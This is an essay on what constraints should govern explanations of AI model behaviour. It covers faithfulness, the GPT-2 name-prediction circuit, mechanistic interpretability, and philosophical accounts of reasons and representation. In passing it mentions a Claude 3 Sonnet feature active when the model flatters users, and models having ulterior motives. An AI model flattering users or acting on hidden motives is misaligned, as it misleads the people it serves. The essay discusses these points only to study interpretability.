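# What constraints should bind explanations of AI model behaviour

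## What an explanation of a model's behaviour claims

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour is an account of why the model gave a certain output. Patients and defendants may want one when the output affects them, doctors and judges when they have to decide how far to trust it, and developers when it is wrong. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI models work, try to find explanations by experiment. An explanation may be a few highlighted words in the input, a diagram of parts inside the model, a remark about what the model was aiming at, or a paragraph that the model wrote itself. Any of these can seem right and still be false of the model. The evidence that would show an explanation to be false depends on exactly what the person offering it claims.

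### Networks, activations and interventions

Most present-day AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed coefficients called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The number that a unit in a layer outputs for a given input is its activation, and the layer's activations together form a vector. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over a great many examples until the outputs are good. As a result, the people who make a network typically do not know how it does its task (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

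A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, and researchers still study it because they can examine its individual parts.

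Intervening on a network means deliberately changing something and observing how the output responds. The change can be to the input, such as swapping a word, or to an activation partway through the computation, with the later layers then running on the new value. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made two kinds of internal change to GPT-2 small. In a knockout, they replaced an attention head's activation with its average over other sentences, which removes information specific to the current sentence. In patching, they replaced it with the activation from a run on a different sentence. They chose not to replace activations with zeros because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual average.

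Someone who studies a network has better access to her subject than a biologist does. She can read every weight, repeat every experiment exactly and change any number at any point. But she lacks an account of the network's arithmetic that a person can follow.

### One sentence, two explanations

A language model that handles English well continues the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Wang and colleagues introduced this task as indirect object identification and ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this type. The model gave the receiver's name a higher probability than the giver's in 99.3% of them, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56. A difference in logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so in a typical sentence the receiver's name was about 35 times as probable as the giver's.

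Despite this apparently near-perfect performance, the model gave the receiver's name an average probability of only 49%, with the rest spread over other possible continuations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task. The prompts may differ, and stricter scoring may account for much of the gap. Either way, giving Juana a higher probability than Kristi is different from producing Juana as the next word, and a good explanation of one need not cover the other.

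Now suppose that two people explain the answer "Juana":

- "The model saw that a giver does not give to herself."
- "The model suppresses the name that occurs twice."

We will call these the giver explanation and the repetition explanation. Both lead to the right answer. Most people would use the giver explanation for a human reader, and it refers to giving. The repetition explanation refers only to a pattern in the text, so it could be true of a machine that had no information about giving.

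### Four kinds of claim

Someone might claim only that the second "Kristi" decided the answer. This is a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and we can test it by replacing the second "Kristi" with "Juana", which should flip the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats heat-maps, which colour the words of a text by their importance, as claims of this kind. It describes a test that erases the highest-scoring words and checks whether the output changes. Passing such a test would not help us choose between the giver explanation and the repetition explanation, because the second "Kristi" matters in both.

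Testing a claim about which internal steps produced an output requires intervening inside the network. Wang and colleagues make such a claim, attributing most of GPT-2 small's performance on the task to 26 attention heads. Some heads mark a name that has already appeared, others steer later heads away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Their account is the repetition explanation with each step assigned to particular heads. It did well on several of their tests but failed the hardest ones.

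A claim about the reason on which the system acted goes further than either. Finding the right concepts at work in a model isn't enough to support it, as Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding a whole proposition would not show whether the model treats it as true, as a goal or as a mere supposition. In the mango sentence, an internal state that responds to givers would not show that the model took the giver to be ruled out as the receiver. One would have to find a state with that content and show that the output depended on it. This doesn't require claiming that the model has a mind. Chalmers, for example, is willing to say that a thermostat represents the present temperature and has a goal temperature.

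The last kind of claim comes from the model. If asked why it answered "Juana", it may well produce the sentence about givers. That sentence is another output of the network, and it needs checking against the other kinds of evidence. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) collected about 570,000 explanations written by people and found that a network trained on them could be made to contradict itself. Her example of a contradiction is "There is a dog in the image" and "There is no dog in the image", said of the same image. Either the explanations did not describe how the network reached its decisions, or the way it reached them was flawed.

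### Reasons and causes

The word "reason" has two senses that people rarely need to distinguish when they talk about each other. A motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent acted. A justifying reason counts in favour of the act, whether or not the agent had it in mind. Many things also cause an act without being anyone's reason for it.

Camburu recounts a case in which the three differ. In a set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others, because staff knew they were at higher risk and treated them faster. Suppose a network learns from these records and then rates an asthmatic patient as low-risk. If the network represents asthma and its output depends on that representation, the patient's asthma may be its motivating reason. The faster treatment is a cause of the rating, because it affected the data that shaped the network's weights. But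 if the records don't include speed of treatment, it is hard to see how the network could have acted on it. Nothing justifies the rating, because asthma raises the risk for an untreated patient.

In the mango example, "Juana" is easy to justify, because a writer who meant that Kristi kept the fruit would have written "herself". That argument would be just as good if the model had picked "Juana" at random. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing a report of a model's decision process with a correct argument for the task. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same point to experiments, where they say researchers should not score explanations against answers that humans have written. People write down what a model should have relied on, but an explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes.

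Readers add to the confusion by attributing human purposes to the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) divides explanations of behaviour into causal attribution, which assigns causes, and social attribution, in which people read human conduct into what they see. Someone who sees "Kristi" highlighted will easily suppose that the model picked out the word for the same purpose a person would have. A highlighted word is not a motivating reason, whichever philosophical account of motivating reasons is correct.

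### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg, to whom researchers commonly trace this pair of terms, credit Herman (2017) and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019). They added the demand that researchers say which of the two they are measuring. They worry that a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, will take that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

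An explanation can help people without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users will make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct outputs, but the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Asking people to rate faithfulness directly is no better, because they would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation.

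*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between the two properties on two datasets. GPT-4o rated plausibility on six aspects, such as clarity, and the paper includes a warning about the small sample. Even a solid correlation would hold only on average, so it wouldn't justify accepting a particular explanation because it reads well.

An explanation leaves things out, so for some inputs it will depart from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness judged by degree, rather than as a yes or no, for particular models, tasks and ranges of input. There is no settled way to measure those degrees. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect measures that make different assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

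### Same outputs, different steps

One assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They state this assumption without defending it, and simple arithmetic provides a counterexample. One way to add the whole numbers from 1 to 4 is to keep a running total (1, 3, 6, 10). Another is to multiply 4 by 5 and halve the result (20, 10). The two procedures agree whichever positive whole number replaces 4, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart.

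The mango task has its own pair. Wang and colleagues describe the task in one place as naming whoever is not the subject of the last clause. In another they give a procedure that lists the names, removes any that occurs twice and outputs what is left. Within the task the two always agree. A slightly longer text separates them:

| Text | Leave out the last clause's subject | Leave out any name that occurs twice |
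|---|---|---|
| Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to | Juana | Juana |
| Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Juana gave it to | Kristi | Kristi |
| Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Juana laughed. Kristi gave it to | Juana | No name left |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if, when run as a model itself, it gives the same outputs as the system it explains. It has explanatory faithfulness if the steps it describes match the steps inside the system. In their formal definition, an explanation *E* of a model *M* must yield a predicted activation *s*ᵢ for each layer *i*. *E* is explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs *D* to the extent that each *s*ᵢ closely matches the model's actual activation *x*ᵢ.

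This is hard to satisfy. The giver explanation doesn't yet predict any activations. Someone would first have to turn it into a procedure and say where in the network each step takes place. The choice of *D* also matters. In an ordinary mango sentence, the subject of the last clause is also the repeated name, so both procedures hold the value "Kristi" at the step before the answer. In "Friends Dana and Ella found a mango at the bar. Rosa gave it to", there is still a giver but no repeated name, so the intermediate values differ. Wang and colleagues used three-name sentences like this for their knockouts because such sentences keep the grammar and remove the repetition.

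The definition still has two weak points. First, a complete printout of the network's arithmetic would match every activation perfectly but wouldn't help anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and want explanations that are compact as well as faithful. Second, "closely" has no definite meaning without a measure of closeness and a required precision. They grant that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. They also hold that each network has a single ideal explanation that others should approximate, but this is open to doubt.

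### Four conditions on a mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability explains models by their internal workings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation in this field as valid only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns only the network, not the software around it. GPT-2 small computes probabilities, and a separate program picks the word that appears on the screen. If that program drew words at random in proportion to their probabilities, it would miss the receiver's name about half the time. So "the program always takes the most probable word" may be part of why "Juana" appeared, but it can't be part of a model-level explanation. The restriction to the network also excludes explanations that rest on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer.

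An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the model. This excludes useful fictions, such as a "grammar module" that predicts the model's answers well but corresponds to no part of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that there is no obvious test of whether such a thing is real. They argue instead that an explanation that correctly predicts the activations layer by layer, and whose states hold up under intervention, would be a miracle if nothing real lay behind it. This argument from success is only as strong as the predictions are detailed.

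The causal-mechanistic condition demands a chain of causes from input to output with no gaps. It excludes three popular ways of explaining:

- by correlation, as when someone predicts ice cream sales from shark attacks, or observes that the answer is nearly always the name that occurs once
- by purpose, as when someone says that the heart exists to pump blood, or that the model answers "Juana" in order to reduce its prediction error
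- by general law, as when someone says that the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated, or that every language model of sufficient size learns this task.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes falsifiable explanations as those that yield testable predictions. By this standard, "the model understood the sentence" is not falsifiable until someone says what result would count against it.

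An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be false. "Heads in the last layers copy whichever name comes first in the text" is about the network, names real components, describes a mechanism and makes a prediction, but the prediction fails on sentences where the receiver comes second. The conditions also exclude other kinds of explanation that may be good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place Chalmers's propositional project outside mechanistic interpretability because it does not supply a causal chain, though they do not mean this as a criticism. The giver explanation does not supply one either. To make it mechanistic, someone would have to say which activations carry the information that Kristi is the giver, and how they lower the score of her name. If the network has no such activations, this cannot be done.

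## Whether attributed reasons must be representable by the system

The giver explanation of "Juana" mentions giving, but a network could answer correctly without any internal state that carries information about giving. Anyone who would reject the explanation because of this accepts the representability requirement, which says that we may attribute a reason to a system only if the system could represent what the reason mentions. A representation here is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses as carrying that information, and that can be wrong about it. Philosophers debated this requirement for people and chess programs long before anyone wanted to explain language models. They disagreed about whether a reason has to be a cause, and about how much of that cause has to be an explicit state inside the system.

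### Capacity, presence and use

The requirement has three versions of increasing strength. The weakest is that the system must be able to represent what the reason mentions. A stronger version is that the system must have represented it on the occasion being explained. The strongest is that the system must also have acted on that representation.

"Able" needs a limit, because with enough further training a large network might come to represent almost anything. On a sensible reading the weights stay as they are, and the network has the capacity if some input would put it into a state with the right content. For the giver explanation, the possible findings sort like this:

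| What an experimenter finds in the network | Capacity | Presence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal state tracks who gives, whatever the text | No | No | No |
| A state tracks givers in some texts but is inactive in the mango sentence | Yes | No | No |
| A state marks Kristi as the giver but serves only some other task, such as choosing a later verb | Yes | Yes | No |
| A state marks Kristi as the giver, and the answer depends on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

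When people name a model's reason for doing something, they ordinarily mean that the model used that reason. Whether the model can represent the reason is still worth checking separately, because if it can't, no further experiment is needed to rule the reason out.

### Reasons as causes

The best-known argument for requiring that a system use the reasons attributed to it comes from Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons and Causes" (1963). *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many philosophers were convinced at the time that a reason could not cause anything. Davidson did more than anyone else to overturn that view.

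Davidson held that a person who acts for a reason has some favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as wanting to do them or feeling obliged to, and believes that this action is of that kind. Suppose that Ana wants to reach the station and believes it is to the left. She might still turn left only to avoid a former colleague. Her want and belief make the turn look just as sensible whether or not they are why she turned, but Davidson argued that they explain it only if she turned *because* of them. He thought the best account of that "because" was causal.

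*Reasons for Action* (2011) traces some confusion about reasons to Davidson's answer and offers a more minimal account. Any account must still distinguish the reasons Ana had from the reason she acted on. For a network, the obvious way to do this is to intervene on it.

Davidson holds that a reason for action pairs a pro attitude with a belief, and the role of the belief supports requiring that an attributed reason be present in the system. If a man steps on your toes, this explains why you step on his only if you believe he did it. The fact leads you to act by way of your belief, and you would have acted the same way if the belief had been false.

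Davidson also noticed that a reason explains an act under one description and not under another. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may unknowingly alert a burglar. Flipping the switch and alerting the burglar are the same act, but his reason explains it under the first description and not the second. GPT-2 small's output can also be described in more than one way, as the receiver's name or as the name that occurs once. It is true that the network named the receiver, but it doesn't follow that it picked the name because it was the receiver's.

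On Davidson's terms, the giver explanation requires the network to have something like the aim of continuing the text well, and something like the belief that Kristi, as the giver, is not the receiver. Both would have to help cause the answer.

### The chess program and its queen

Daniel Dennett gave a counterexample in "A Cure for the Common Code?", which appeared in 1977 and again in a 1978 collection. Cummins (1986) quotes the passage in *Inexplicit Information*. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board. Yet nothing the rival program represented meant "I should get my queen out early". Dennett thought the tendency emerged from the program's other workings, and he saw nothing wrong with the designer's description.

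The example is a problem for Jerry Fodor, who introduced the language of thought hypothesis in a 1975 book, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. Crane (1990) explains in *The Language of Thought* that supporters mean the hypothesis literally. They hold that anyone with a belief or desire has a sentence with the same content written in her head, in a mental language. If having a belief requires this, the rival program didn't think that it should get its queen out early.

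*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) sets out Dennett's intentional stance, a general theory of attributing beliefs and desires. One could predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but either would take enormous effort. It is far easier to treat the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and the position. An opponent can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from wisest to most foolish and expect the computer to play one of the best four. For Dennett, if treating something as having beliefs and desires makes it much easier to predict, we can say that it has them.

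By that standard, the giver and repetition explanations do equally well on ordinary mango sentences, since both predict the receiver's name, which GPT-2 small nearly always prefers. They make different predictions for the longer text where Juana laughs before Kristi gives the mango away, so someone who adopts the intentional stance can choose between them by behaviour alone, given a wide enough range of texts.

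Fodor's answer in *Psychosemantics* (1987) included the slogan "no intentional causation without explicit representation". If a thought helps cause an action, an actual state with that content must be among the causes. He conceded that engineers can wire a program into a machine's hardware without explicitly representing it in memory, but held that the machine must represent the data on which the program works. Fodor could therefore grant that the rival program tended to bring out its queen and deny that this tendency was one of its thoughts.

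The concession can look like a retreat, since it exempts the case that Dennett raised. The line between rules and data may also seem arbitrary, since AI researchers decided, as Cummins recalls, that whether to store knowledge as procedures or as statements depended on convenience. But how a finished program stores something is a fact about that program. Suppose that one program sets a goal of moving its queen and a rival brings the queen out without any such goal. Erasing the goal would change how the first program plays, but the rival has no goal to erase. The difference matters to anyone who has to repair the programs, though it may not matter to an opponent.

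Fodor's division helps in the mango case. If the giver explanation is true, the network must represent "Kristi is the giver", which is data about this sentence, but it could follow the general rule "givers do not give to themselves" without representing it. The repetition explanation divides in the same way. Some heads in GPT-2 small mark a name that has already appeared, so their activations may represent the data, but the network does not have to represent the rule "suppress repeated names".

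This suggests replacing "The model saw that a giver does not give to herself", which implies that the network knows the rule, with "The model took Kristi to be the giver and ruled her out". The second wording is a weaker claim, but it keeps the part that an experiment could test.

### Information that no state represents

Cummins described several ways a program might come to bring its queen out early. In the first, which he considered boring, a program with the rule "deploy the highest-rated piece" may, while running, construct the goal of deploying its queen. It then represents that goal, although nobody wrote it into the program.

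In other cases the information lies in the order of the steps. A fault-finding program might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Its having reached the capacitors then implies that the power supply is fine, even if no entry in memory records this. A chess program might likewise consider its pieces from the lowest-rated upwards, going on to the next piece whenever it finds no move aggressive enough. Since aggressive moves are rare in the opening, it would get to the queen too soon.

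The information can also lie partly in the surroundings. Directions that list only turns and landmarks may lead to Cummins's house, but nobody could tell from them where the house is without the streets or a map. Similarly, good opponents may keep drawing out the queen of a chess program that has weak tactics for controlling the centre. Cummins thinks it is misleading to say of this program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early", because getting the queen out is the opponent's goal.

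Alternatively, the program might execute an instruction to deploy the queen early without representing that instruction. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching. Only the programmer believed that the queen should come out early. For Cummins, a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence, and an instruction that the program merely executes is neither.

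Executing a rule and reasoning from a belief have different effects. An expert repairer who follows the rule "if it doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in" goes straight to the plug. A novice who believes that an unplugged appliance won't start has to work out what to do. Cummins expects the novice to be slower and make different kinds of errors. An experimenter could look for such differences in a network too.

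The mango sentences resemble the directions to Cummins's house. In the standard sentences, the name that occurs twice is always the giver's, so a network that suppresses repeated names will avoid naming the giver. This works because of how people wrote the sentences. "The model avoids the giver" describes the result well enough, but if the giver's name occurred only once, the same mechanism would not stop the network from choosing it.

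Cummins does not treat such information as second-rate. He holds that cognitive science explains behaviour mainly by the rules a system executes, because the knowledge a system represents can affect its behaviour only through those rules. Someone who denies that GPT-2 small acted on the giver's identity can still explain its answer in full.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Two rules can fit the same behaviour even if only one guides it. Quine (1970) illustrates this in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* with two English grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. Some Danish schoolboys learn English by one grammar and some by the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, because both describe it correctly. But each guides only the boys who learned it, because guiding is a matter of cause and effect. Quine adds that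 a rule guides someone only if he knows it and can state it.

Native speakers of English mostly can't state its rules, but Noam Chomsky held that they follow a particular grammar without being aware of it. Quine didn't dismiss the idea, but he wanted to know what evidence could favour one grammar over another that allows the same sentences. He suggested looking at which transformations or inferences people are disposed to make. He didn't think it would help to ask speakers whether the real parts of "ABC" are "AB" and "C" or "A" and "BC", because we don't yet understand that question ourselves.

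The rules "leave out the last clause's subject" and "leave out any name that occurs twice" are like the two grammars, since both fit every standard mango sentence. Asking a present-day chat model to state a rule is a poor test of whether the rule guides it, because the model could explain both rules fluently even if neither influenced its answers. Quine's remark that guiding is a matter of cause and effect is more useful.

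Gareth Evans (1981) and Martin Davies (1987) proposed a criterion for the middle ground that had puzzled Quine. It requires only that the causal structure of a speaker's ability mirror the structure of the rules. The speaker need not state the rules or have inner sentences that express them.

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences. One theory of this language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another gives a meaning for each of the twenty words and a way of combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, but they would be true of different speakers. If a speaker relies on a single state to understand all ten sentences that contain a certain name, she should lose all ten at once when that state is damaged. A speaker who had memorised a hundred separate meanings could lose any one of them and keep the rest.

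In Davies's general version of the condition, where the theory uses one rule to derive several results, a single state of the speaker must be a common cause of the matching judgements. This helps explain what it takes for a particular rule to be built in, which Fodor's concession left open. Evans did not regard such states as beliefs, because they serve a single purpose, whereas someone who believes that a food is poisonous can use that belief to stay safe or to harm an enemy.

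With a hundred names, the mango task would have 9,900 ordered pairs of giver and receiver. A network might have memorised an answer for each pair, or it might use the same few components for all of them. In GPT-2 small, 26 heads account for most of the performance on the task, which suggests shared components but doesn't favour the giver explanation over the repetition explanation. The giver explanation also requires the same state to be at work when no name repeats, as in the sentence where Rosa gives the mango to Dana or Ella.

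In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) hold that a physical system implements a computation if we can translate between the two so that matching interventions have matching effects. They also connect what a state represents to its causal role.

A weakness of this approach is that a system's causal structure depends on how we divide it into parts. Geiger and colleagues describe two small circuits that give the same answer for every setting of their four inputs. One circuit makes two separate comparisons and then combines them. In the other, a single part computes the answer directly from all four inputs and passes it on. A reversible relabelling of the values turns one circuit into the other. They warn that if we allow relabellings too freely, we may accept too many claims about what a system represents. The claim that a network mirrors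 a rule therefore can't be tested until someone states the translation between the two.

### Whether the system must see the reason as a reason

In "What Is Inference?" (2014), Paul Boghossian argued that inference requires more than using representations. Under his taking condition, someone who makes an inference must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. One of his examples is a habitually depressed man whose thought that he is having fun regularly causes him to think of how much suffering there is in the world. The man has not made an inference, because one representation has merely set off another.

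So causation by a representation does not seem to be enough. But if "taking" means representing a further proposition, that the premises support the conclusion, the result is an infinite regress, which Lewis Carroll described in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises but will not accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a third, which states that if the two are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts this as well, but then wants a fourth premise that links the first three to the conclusion, and so on.

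A network would face the same regress. Suppose it represents that Kristi is the giver and that the giver is not the receiver. If it must also represent that these two facts support ruling out Kristi, then that all three together support ruling her out, and so on, it will need infinitely many representations before it can answer "Juana". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, could not form them all.

Boghossian discusses the regress and considers treating rule-following as something we cannot analyse further. A simpler solution, in line with Fodor's concession, is to let the system move from premises to conclusion by executing a rule. Human reasoners must also do this at some point, so demanding more of a network would be unfair.

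One reasonable condition for treating a representation as a reason is that it affects the output in a way that fits its content. Suppose a model is predicting who receives a gift. If an internal state marks Kristi as the giver, it should lower the score of "Kristi", and changing it to mark Juana should lower the score of "Juana" instead. If every change to the state had the same effect, regardless of whom it marked, the state would be a cause of the answer but a poor candidate for a reason.

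Some explanations mention support, such as the claim that a model answered because it judged the evidence to be strong enough. The system must then be able to represent the strength of the evidence, because that is part of the attributed reason. This requirement does not create a regress, because it does not apply to every step.

### Attitudes without minds, and logs of reasons

Davidson's account mentions beliefs, and a network could have representations without beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue for this possibility in *Are Language Models Rational?* A false belief is defective as a belief, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. If a model is trained only to predict text, a false representation of the world that helps it do so is not defective. By this argument, GPT-2 small, which learned only to predict text, has no beliefs.

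Hofweber and colleagues think later training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, truth may become a standard for the model's internal states. But it may not, since raters can only reward what looks true to them.

We can apply the representability requirement without first settling whether the system has a mind. Chalmers proposes generalised propositional attitudes, which play roles like those of beliefs and goals but don't require a mind. They need not be structured like sentences, so a map-like state can count. We can then replace the belief and want in Davidson's account with a belief-like state and a goal-like state, and ask whether those states caused the output.

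Chalmers also describes a way of finding such states, which he calls computational interpretation. It starts from the algorithm and its current states. Davidson's later work on interpretation tried to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the person. For a neural network, Chalmers's interpreter has the structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about the environment. With this information, she does not have to settle for predicting behaviour, as Dennett does. She also does not need to find Fodor's sentences in a language of thought, because Chalmers allows that networks without one can have attitudes.

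The long-term goal is thought logging, in which one system would list another's attitudes over time. In Chalmers's chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. He suggests limiting the log to attitudes that are active at the time, or to the most significant ones.

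Reason logging would add a link from one attitude to a later one wherever the first played a substantial part in forming the second. This is close to the strongest form of the requirement. A log that supported the giver explanation would contain "Kristi is the giver", linked to "Kristi is not the receiver". A log that supported the repetition explanation would contain "Kristi" as a name already used, linked to the suppression of that name. Dennett's program might have a log with many positions and candidate moves but no entry about bringing the queen out early.

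No such logging system exists for any large model, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. He also shows how easily someone could write a false entry in the log. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model, that is active when the model flatters its user, and they labelled it "sycophancy". Chalmers points out that a system, like a person, can flatter without having the concept of flattery. The model might have the goal of being sycophantic, but the feature's activity doesn't establish this.

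The language of the log is a further difficulty. Chalmers wants to allow for propositions that neither our language nor the system's own can express, and thinks we may need new notation to capture them even imperfectly. For example, a state in GPT-2 small might track something close to being a giver that also covers some subjects of "show" and "tell". The entry "Kristi is the giver" would then be approximate. Rejecting it outright for that would be unreasonable, but the person who writes it should be able to say on which inputs the English words don't match the state.

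### The case for everyday psychological explanations

Zerilli thinks we can often do without any of this. He is concerned with people who want to know whether an automated decision about them was justified. They are used to explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, for example, that a judge was lenient because she believed the offender was remorseful. Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over a human official's job, we should start by holding it to the same standard of explanation.

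Zerilli also defends such explanations because they are short. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents want the two or three considerations that weighed with the majority, and brain scans of the councillors would be no use to them. Good explanations of this kind also let people predict further decisions. Zerilli imagines a parole system that rates prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness. Anyone who knows this can predict a low rating for a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence scores 7. For his purpose, an attributed belief only has to play the role of a belief in our account of the system and help us predict what the system will do. It need not match a real state inside the system, and he does not claim that the system literally has beliefs.

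Zerilli is right about brevity, and the representability requirement allows it. He describes a classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. The explanation "It took the snow as a sign of a wolf" is short, uses everyday psychological terms, and is enough to show a reader that the decision was unjustified. It could also meet the requirement if the network has a state for snow, or for something similar such as white ground, and the classification depended on that state.

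Prediction gives weaker support to Zerilli's view. He mentions a risk tool that uses 137 variables, whose results researchers could predict from a person's age and number of previous convictions. This doesn't show that the tool relied only on those two. A harder case is a system that never receives a prisoner's race but does receive criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race in the data. Zerilli admits that naming race as the reason for a high score would be somewhat misleading, but he would still value the explanation if it predicted the scores accurately.

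He also says that an explanation should name the factors that were actually operative, and that prediction serves to verify this, but in the race example prediction doesn't verify it. Unless the network combines its inputs into some internal stand-in for race, race was not its reason. A prisoner told that race was the reason may ask for a new score with race left out, and will get the same score. He would do better to challenge the use of criminal history and age, and he could still object that the system disadvantages people of his race.

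The comparison with human officials supports the requirement. If we learn that a judge never saw or heard of a report, we stop saying that she was lenient because of it, however well the report would have predicted her sentence. We apply this standard without a brain scan or a theory of how brains work.

Zerilli himself wants deeper explanations when everyday ones fail to predict, when the system has malfunctioned, or when it relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of. His argument also assumes that the systems have no ulterior motives. He defends this assumption only for systems that learn from labelled examples to make a particular prediction, such as a risk score. Anyone applying his argument to a chat model or an agent would have to defend the assumption separately.

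### Causes that the system cannot represent

The representability requirement applies only to motivating reasons, so a causal explanation may mention facts that the system cannot represent. For example, a language model may miscount the letters in a word because its input is split into multi-letter tokens, and it receives a code for each token rather than the individual letters. This explanation can be true even if the model has no representation of how the software divides words. A person can likewise misread a sign because of an eye defect she has never heard of.

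The explanation still needs testing. One could put spaces between the letters, so that the software is likely to give each letter its own token, and see whether the count becomes more accurate. An improvement would support the explanation, but it wouldn't suggest that the model was reasoning about tokens.

"Because" can introduce either a reason or a cause, so it is often unclear which a speaker means. Phrases such as "it saw that", "it took X to be" and "in order to" usually signal a reason. For example, "The model avoided 'race' as a topic in order to protect its reputation" requires the model to have a representation of its reputation. If there is no evidence of such a representation, the speaker can often restate the claim as one about causes, such as "The model avoids the topic because raters marked down answers that discussed it", which needs evidence about the raters and the training.

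The giver explanation can hold in the same way. People know that givers rarely give to themselves, and this knowledge shapes the sentences they write about gifts. Those sentences may have taught GPT-2 small to suppress the repeated name. If so, facts about giving help explain why the model answers "Juana", even if the model cannot represent giving. One could test this version by examining the training text, or by training a second model on text without the pattern.

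## Choosing terms the system could represent

The wording of an explanation implies claims about the network. "The model took Kristi to be the giver" requires a state that tracks givers, while "the model took Kristi to be the name before 'gave'" requires only a state that tracks word order. To choose between such wordings, we need to know what forms a network's states can take and what the network's construction prevents them from representing.

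### How a network may encode content

The simplest code would give each concept its own neuron, or unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron for "blue" whose activation would be large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Changing that activation would shift the output towards or away from blue things. But many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and no single human word accurately describes what one of them responds to.

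Content can also be spread across several neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network, part of which takes two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. One neuron computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. If each input is 0 or 1, both neurons output 0 when the inputs match. When the inputs differ, one neuron outputs 1, but which one depends on the inputs. Neither neuron alone is enough to tell whether the inputs match, but the sum of their outputs is 0 when the inputs match and 1 when they differ.

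A weighted sum of this kind measures how far the activation vector extends along a certain direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, such directions are the basic units in which networks represent concepts. In its strong version, all concepts work this way, and we can approximate an activation vector *h* as a sum of directions *φ*ᵢ, each multiplied by a strength *α*ᵢ that depends on the input:

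*h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + …

There is good evidence for the weak version, which says only that some concepts work this way. Simple classifiers called probes can detect many properties using weighted sums of activations, and researchers can steer a model's output by adding a direction to its activations. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and warn against assuming that a direction captures a whole concept. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusing.

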